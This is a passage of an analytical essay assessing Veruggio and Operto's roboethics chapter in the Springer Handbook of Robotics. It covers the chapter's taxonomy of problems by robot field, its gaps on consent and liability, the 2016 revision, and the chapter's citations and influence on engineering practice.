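| Unpredictable behaviour | Humanoids; servants and homes; network; military |
| Liability | Servants and homes; network; military |
| Privacy | Servants and homes; network |
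| Technology addiction | Servants and homes; outdoor; edutainment |
| Dual use | Outdoor |

The taxonomy's placement of problems can be arbitrary, as with dual use, the use of one technology for both civilian and military or harmful purposes. Veruggio notes elsewhere in the Roadmap that every technology can be misused, but in the taxonomy he lists dual use only under outdoor robots, and his recommendations there do not address it. The outdoor category also includes autonomous road vehicles. Its listed problems include the exploitation of the planet and threats to other forms of life, but it does not discuss who is liable when a car hits a pedestrian.

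Many robots also belong in more than one field, so the problems an engineer finds for a robot depend on which field the engineer looks under. The old man's robot could be a humanoid, a household servant or an assistive device, since Veruggio mentions care of the elderly under all three. An engineer who looks under servants and homes will find privacy, liability and the mental health of lonely people, while one who looks under health care will find cost, size, dependability and the danger of a breakdown during surgery.

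The health-care list is the weakest of the eight. It consists mostly of engineering problems, and one of them, reduced dexterity for the surgeon, is hard to reconcile with the claim among the benefits that surgical robots restore dexterity. The list may mix ordinary keyhole surgery with the robotic kind. It also omits consent and privacy, although the Roadmap's own principles include informed consent, privacy and confidentiality. Patients may want to know how much of an operation a machine will perform, and a robot that nurses someone at home can collect a lot of private information. Veruggio does recommend a joint committee with "bioethics people", who would presumably have raised both points.

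Earlier in the Roadmap, in a passage on robotic devices connected to the nervous system, Veruggio borrows several better questions than those in the health-care list from J. J. Wagner, D. M. Cannon and Machiel Van der Loos. The questions are when it is acceptable to start using such a device, how to weigh its risks against its benefits, who is responsible if it does harm, and where repair ends and enhancement begins. An artificial limb, for example, might restore an ordinary grip or give its owner a much stronger one. None of these questions appears in the health-care list, where someone who builds artificial limbs would look for them.

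The chapter's headings do not show whether Veruggio and Operto fixed this. None of the four headings on health care mentions consent or privacy, but separate subsections for surgery, biorobotics and biomechatronics would leave room to discuss the different questions each field raises. The bibliography suggests they had read more medical ethics by then. Unlike the Roadmap's, it includes V. R. Potter's books on bioethics, an article on neuroethics by Judy Illes and Stephanie Bird, and a 2007 article by Van der Loos in a journal of healthcare ethics.

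More subsections would not fix the repetition and could make it worse, because there are already fifteen places where liability could be mentioned or missed. It would be simpler to begin with a short list of common problems for every engineer to read, then cover those specific to each field. Veruggio's Roadmap has part of such a list in its section on the information society, which covers dual use, addiction, emotional bonds with machines and unequal access to technology. The chapter has a section with nearly the same title, three sections before the taxonomy. The list would also need to include liability and unpredictability, which recur most often but are missing from the Roadmap's version.

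## What did a place in the handbook do for robot ethics?

Most engineers who came across the chapter probably found it in a handbook that they or their library already had. The first edition has 64 chapters by 165 authors. In their preface, Siciliano and Khatib write that at least three people reviewed each chapter, usually the editor of that part of the book and two authors of related chapters. Outside experts sometimes joined them. Chapters had two rounds of review, and some needed a third. The editors also held full-day workshops in the spring of 2005 and 2006, which most of the authors attended.

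The handbook was a success. In February 2009 the Association of American Publishers gave it two PROSE awards, one for engineering and technology and a broader one for the physical sciences and mathematics. That month G. Trajkovski reviewed it in *Choice*, a magazine for academic librarians, and rated it "Essential", according to a bookseller's page for the handbook. In the preface to the second edition, Siciliano and Khatib write that it was Springer's best-selling engineering book for seven years and that readers downloaded nearly 40,000 chapters a year. That averages about 600 downloads a year per chapter, though some chapters were surely downloaded more than others, and the preface gives no figures for single chapters.

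By including the chapter, the editors told engineers that ethics was part of robotics. They gave it 26 pages, almost exactly the average for the book, so it wasn't a token. The review process is weaker evidence that its arguments are good. Daniela Rus, a specialist in distributed robots at MIT, edited the part of the book that contains the chapter, on human-centred and lifelike robotics. Its other chapters cover subjects such as humanoids, safety and machine perception. Unless the editors brought in an outsider, the reviewers were probably engineers and scientists, who would have been better at catching a mistake about surgical robots than a gap in the argument about precaution. A few contributors did know robot ethics, including Van der Loos, who co-wrote the chapter on rehabilitation robots and whose questions about neural devices Veruggio had borrowed for the Roadmap.

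A handbook chapter also has no authority over engineers, who can ignore it and still use the rest of the book. The editors arranged the book in three layers, from foundations such as kinematics and control up to advanced applications, and put ethics at the end of the third. An engineer designing a robot to bring an old man his meals might turn to the chapter on domestic robots. That chapter has no section on ethics, and its last section before the conclusions is called "Domestic Robotics: It Is the Business Case Which Matters".

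### Ethics elsewhere in the book

Besides the roboethics chapter, two of the handbook's four forewords mention ethics, while those by Roth and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks don't. Georges Giralt, a retired research director at LAAS in Toulouse, expects personal robots to share high-level decisions with their users, and thinks this will raise "ethical problems" as well as research questions. He also warns that machines in physical contact with people may behave in unwanted and unsafe ways, and wants researchers to deal with safety from the start. Hirochika Inoue, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, lists ethics among the viewpoints from which people should study robotics, along with law, insurance, drama and sports science. He says it is still an open question whether robots can help to secure peace and prosperity.

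Giralt and Inoue wrote in late 2007, when most of the chapters were finished, so they may have had Veruggio and Operto's chapter in mind, though neither says so. Giralt's laboratory had backed the Genoa meeting, which makes him a less independent source than Inoue.

The chapter on rehabilitation and health care robots, by Van der Loos and David Reinkensmeyer, has a section (53.6) called "Safety, Ethics, Access, and Economics". At about a page, it is too short to cover any of the four in depth. But someone who builds artificial limbs would come across it while reading about them, without having to look for a separate chapter 250 pages later. That may make it more likely to change what engineers do than several pages at the back of the handbook.

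The second edition keeps this section and has another like it, also about a page long, on ethical and safety considerations. It ends Maja Matarić and Brian Scassellati's chapter on socially assistive robots, which help people more through conversation and encouragement than through physical contact.

Neither edition of the handbook has a chapter on military robots, although both cover flying robots and mine clearing. A reader looking for material on robots as weapons would have had to start with the ethics chapter, so its thin treatment of the subject mattered more than it would have alongside a military chapter.

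### The 2016 version

Siciliano and Khatib began the second edition in 2011. They revised most of the old chapters and added fifteen new ones on emerging topics. In *Second edition of Springer Handbook of Robotics*, a post announcing the book, Siciliano (2017) says the editors deliberately teamed up authors who had never worked together. Bekey, the new third author of the roboethics chapter, already had a connection to Veruggio, who had co-written a chapter in *Robot Ethics*, the 2012 MIT Press collection that Bekey edited with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney.

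| | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the book | Last of 64 chapters | Last of 80 chapters |
| Main sections | 16 | 12 |
| Length | 26 pages | About 26 pages |
| Length of the taxonomy | About 8 pages | About 9 pages |
| Length of the whole book | More than 1,650 pages | More than 2,300 pages |

The chapter did not grow with the book, but its contents moved from theory towards law. The main sections "What Is a Robot?", "Ethics and Morality" and "Moral Theories" are gone, though some of their material may survive under "Ethics in Science and Technology", which grew from about one page to three. The list of abbreviations no longer includes artificial moral agents, which fits the view Veruggio had reached by 2010 that only human beings can bear moral responsibility. Two new sections cover human principles and rights and legal issues, and a third is called "Roboethics Enforced: From Ideals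 to Rules".

The first version described tools and principles and left engineers to apply them, so it most needed a section on enforcement. The later version has one, but it is only about a page long, as is the section on legal issues. The taxonomy still takes up a third of the chapter.

Keeping the taxonomy was the more doubtful decision. According to the new abstract, it is still based on the EURON Roadmap, whose ten-year limit ended in 2016, the year the second edition appeared. Veruggio, Operto and Bekey may have rewritten the entries, but a scheme from the early 2000s was an odd way to classify the robots of that time.

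The bibliography shows more change. Of its 66 references, 16 date from 2009 or later, and at least seven of those are about war or weapons. They include Ron Arkin's book on governing lethal behaviour in autonomous robots, an article by Asaro on banning autonomous weapons, and two pieces by Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who has campaigned against such weapons. One of Sharkey's pieces is about proportionality, the rule in the laws of war that an attack must not harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. The Roadmap's list of military problems had left out civilian deaths, but Veruggio and his co-authors had since at least read writers who made those deaths their main concern.

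Parts of the new version were already old when it appeared. According to the abstract, it describes roboethics nine years after the worldwide debate began, which means 2013 if we count from the Sanremo symposium of 2004. Apart from industry statistics from 2014, none of the dated references is later than 2012. Slow production is normal for a book of this size, but it is a disadvantage for a chapter whose subject changes with current events.

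Veruggio, Operto and Bekey also added three short videos: an introduction, one on prostheses and one on military robots. They are among more than 700 videos that anyone can watch for free on the handbook's website.

The handbook has no third edition, and there is no public sign that one is planned. In 2024, Springer's page for Siciliano and Khatib still listed the 2016 edition as the latest, and booksellers listed nothing newer in June 2026. The two editors have meanwhile worked with Ang on a larger book, the *Encyclopedia of Robotics* (2026), which Springer announced at 4,000 pages for January 2026. According to a bookseller's description, the encyclopedia will explain the "socio-ethical parameters" of robotics along with the scientific ones. The same listing still has "2023 ed." in its title, so publication had probably been delayed before.

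### Who cites the chapter?

In June 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 70 citations for the 2008 chapter and 43 for the 2016 one, or about four a year for each. Crossref counts only the references that publishers send it, so it misses many books and reports, and it doesn't track whether companies or university courses used the chapter. Even so, these numbers are modest for a chapter in such a widely read book.

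One reason is that the handbook chapter was Veruggio and Operto's third account of roboethics in about two years, and people who want to credit the idea often cite an earlier one. Capurro credits the word to a 2006 text by Veruggio. The anthology *Machine ethics and robot ethics* opens its part on robot ethics with Veruggio and Operto's journal article from the same year. That article is free to read and came out before the chapter, which are good reasons to prefer it.

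Those who do cite the chapter seem to use it mainly for its definition. Marion Hersh, for example, finds early approaches based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics too limited. She uses Veruggio and Operto's definition because it is general enough to cover the wider social effects of robots, and she suggests extending it to the environment and other species. This use draws on one sentence of a 26-page chapter and leaves aside the taxonomy, which was the part meant for engineers.

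The books that followed are harder to interpret. The subtitle of the MIT Press collection, *The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*, swaps two words in the chapter's subtitle, but the phrase is an obvious one. By 2016 the chapter was clearly drawing on the collection, since its second version cites four contributions to it. The engineer Spyros Tzafestas used Veruggio's word in the title of a textbook, *Roboethics: A Navigating Overview*. The textbook was volume 79 of a series on control and automation, so it was aimed at much the same readers as the handbook. However, Tzafestas edited the series himself, and his title shows the success of the word more than of the chapter.

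### Did it record a debate, make it respectable, or change practice?

The chapter recorded an existing debate, as Veruggio and Operto acknowledge in its abstract, and later roboticists have used the handbook as a record of it. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of 31 researchers after a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. To show that ethics is not new to roboticists, it cites the EURON Roadmap and articles in robotics publications, "including the Handbook of Robotics". The text does not name the chapter, but Veruggio and Operto's is the most likely candidate. The debate their chapter recorded was largely among people whom Veruggio and his allies had brought together, and the handbook preserved it more permanently than a website or a set of workshop slides would have.

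It is less clear that the chapter made the debate respectable among roboticists, though there is some evidence that it did. Siciliano was president of the Robotics and Automation Society when the book came out, and a subject that he and Khatib had put in their handbook was hard to dismiss. He later gave a TEDx talk on roboethics, which McCarthy (2016) recommended as "fascinating and important" in *Robot Ethics*, a blog post for mechanical engineers that described the subject as a growing area of research. In 2019 Siciliano and Tamburrini published an article on the ethics of robotics, which discusses, among other things, whether society has a duty to compensate people who lose their jobs to robots. Outside engineering, Fondazione Bassetti singled out this chapter when it announced the handbook to its readers in 2008.

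But robot ethics had become respectable earlier, at least among the people who ran the field. The society had set up its roboethics committee four years before the book appeared. Raja Chatila's career shows how hard it is to isolate the handbook's influence. He edited a part of the handbook in both editions, sat on a French ethics committee for computing research, became president of the society for 2014 and 2015, and co-wrote the responsible robotics roadmap with 30 others. The handbook may have contributed to some of this, but the laboratory he later directed had already helped to propose the meeting in Genoa. The chapter probably did more for engineers who had never been to such a meeting, including those who regarded their work as purely technical. A survey of their attitudes before and after 2008 could show whether it did, but citations can't, because an engineer who reads a chapter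 on ethics and returns to designing grippers has no reason to cite it.

The evidence that the chapter changed practice is weakest. Araiza-Illan and colleagues mention two sources of guidance for engineers, BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of IEEE guidelines that draws on more than 250 experts. They present these as later steps in the same discussion but do not trace either to the handbook. Similar content is weak evidence of influence, because European lawmakers who wanted machines to keep records could have taken the idea from aircraft, as Veruggio did.

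Some of Araiza-Illan and colleagues' recommendations also suggest how little had changed. They want engineering courses to include responsible design, safety standards and the possible consequences of misuse, and they warn that without ethics education "we are at risk". By then the handbook, which was written for graduate students as well as researchers, had contained a chapter on these subjects for seventeen years.
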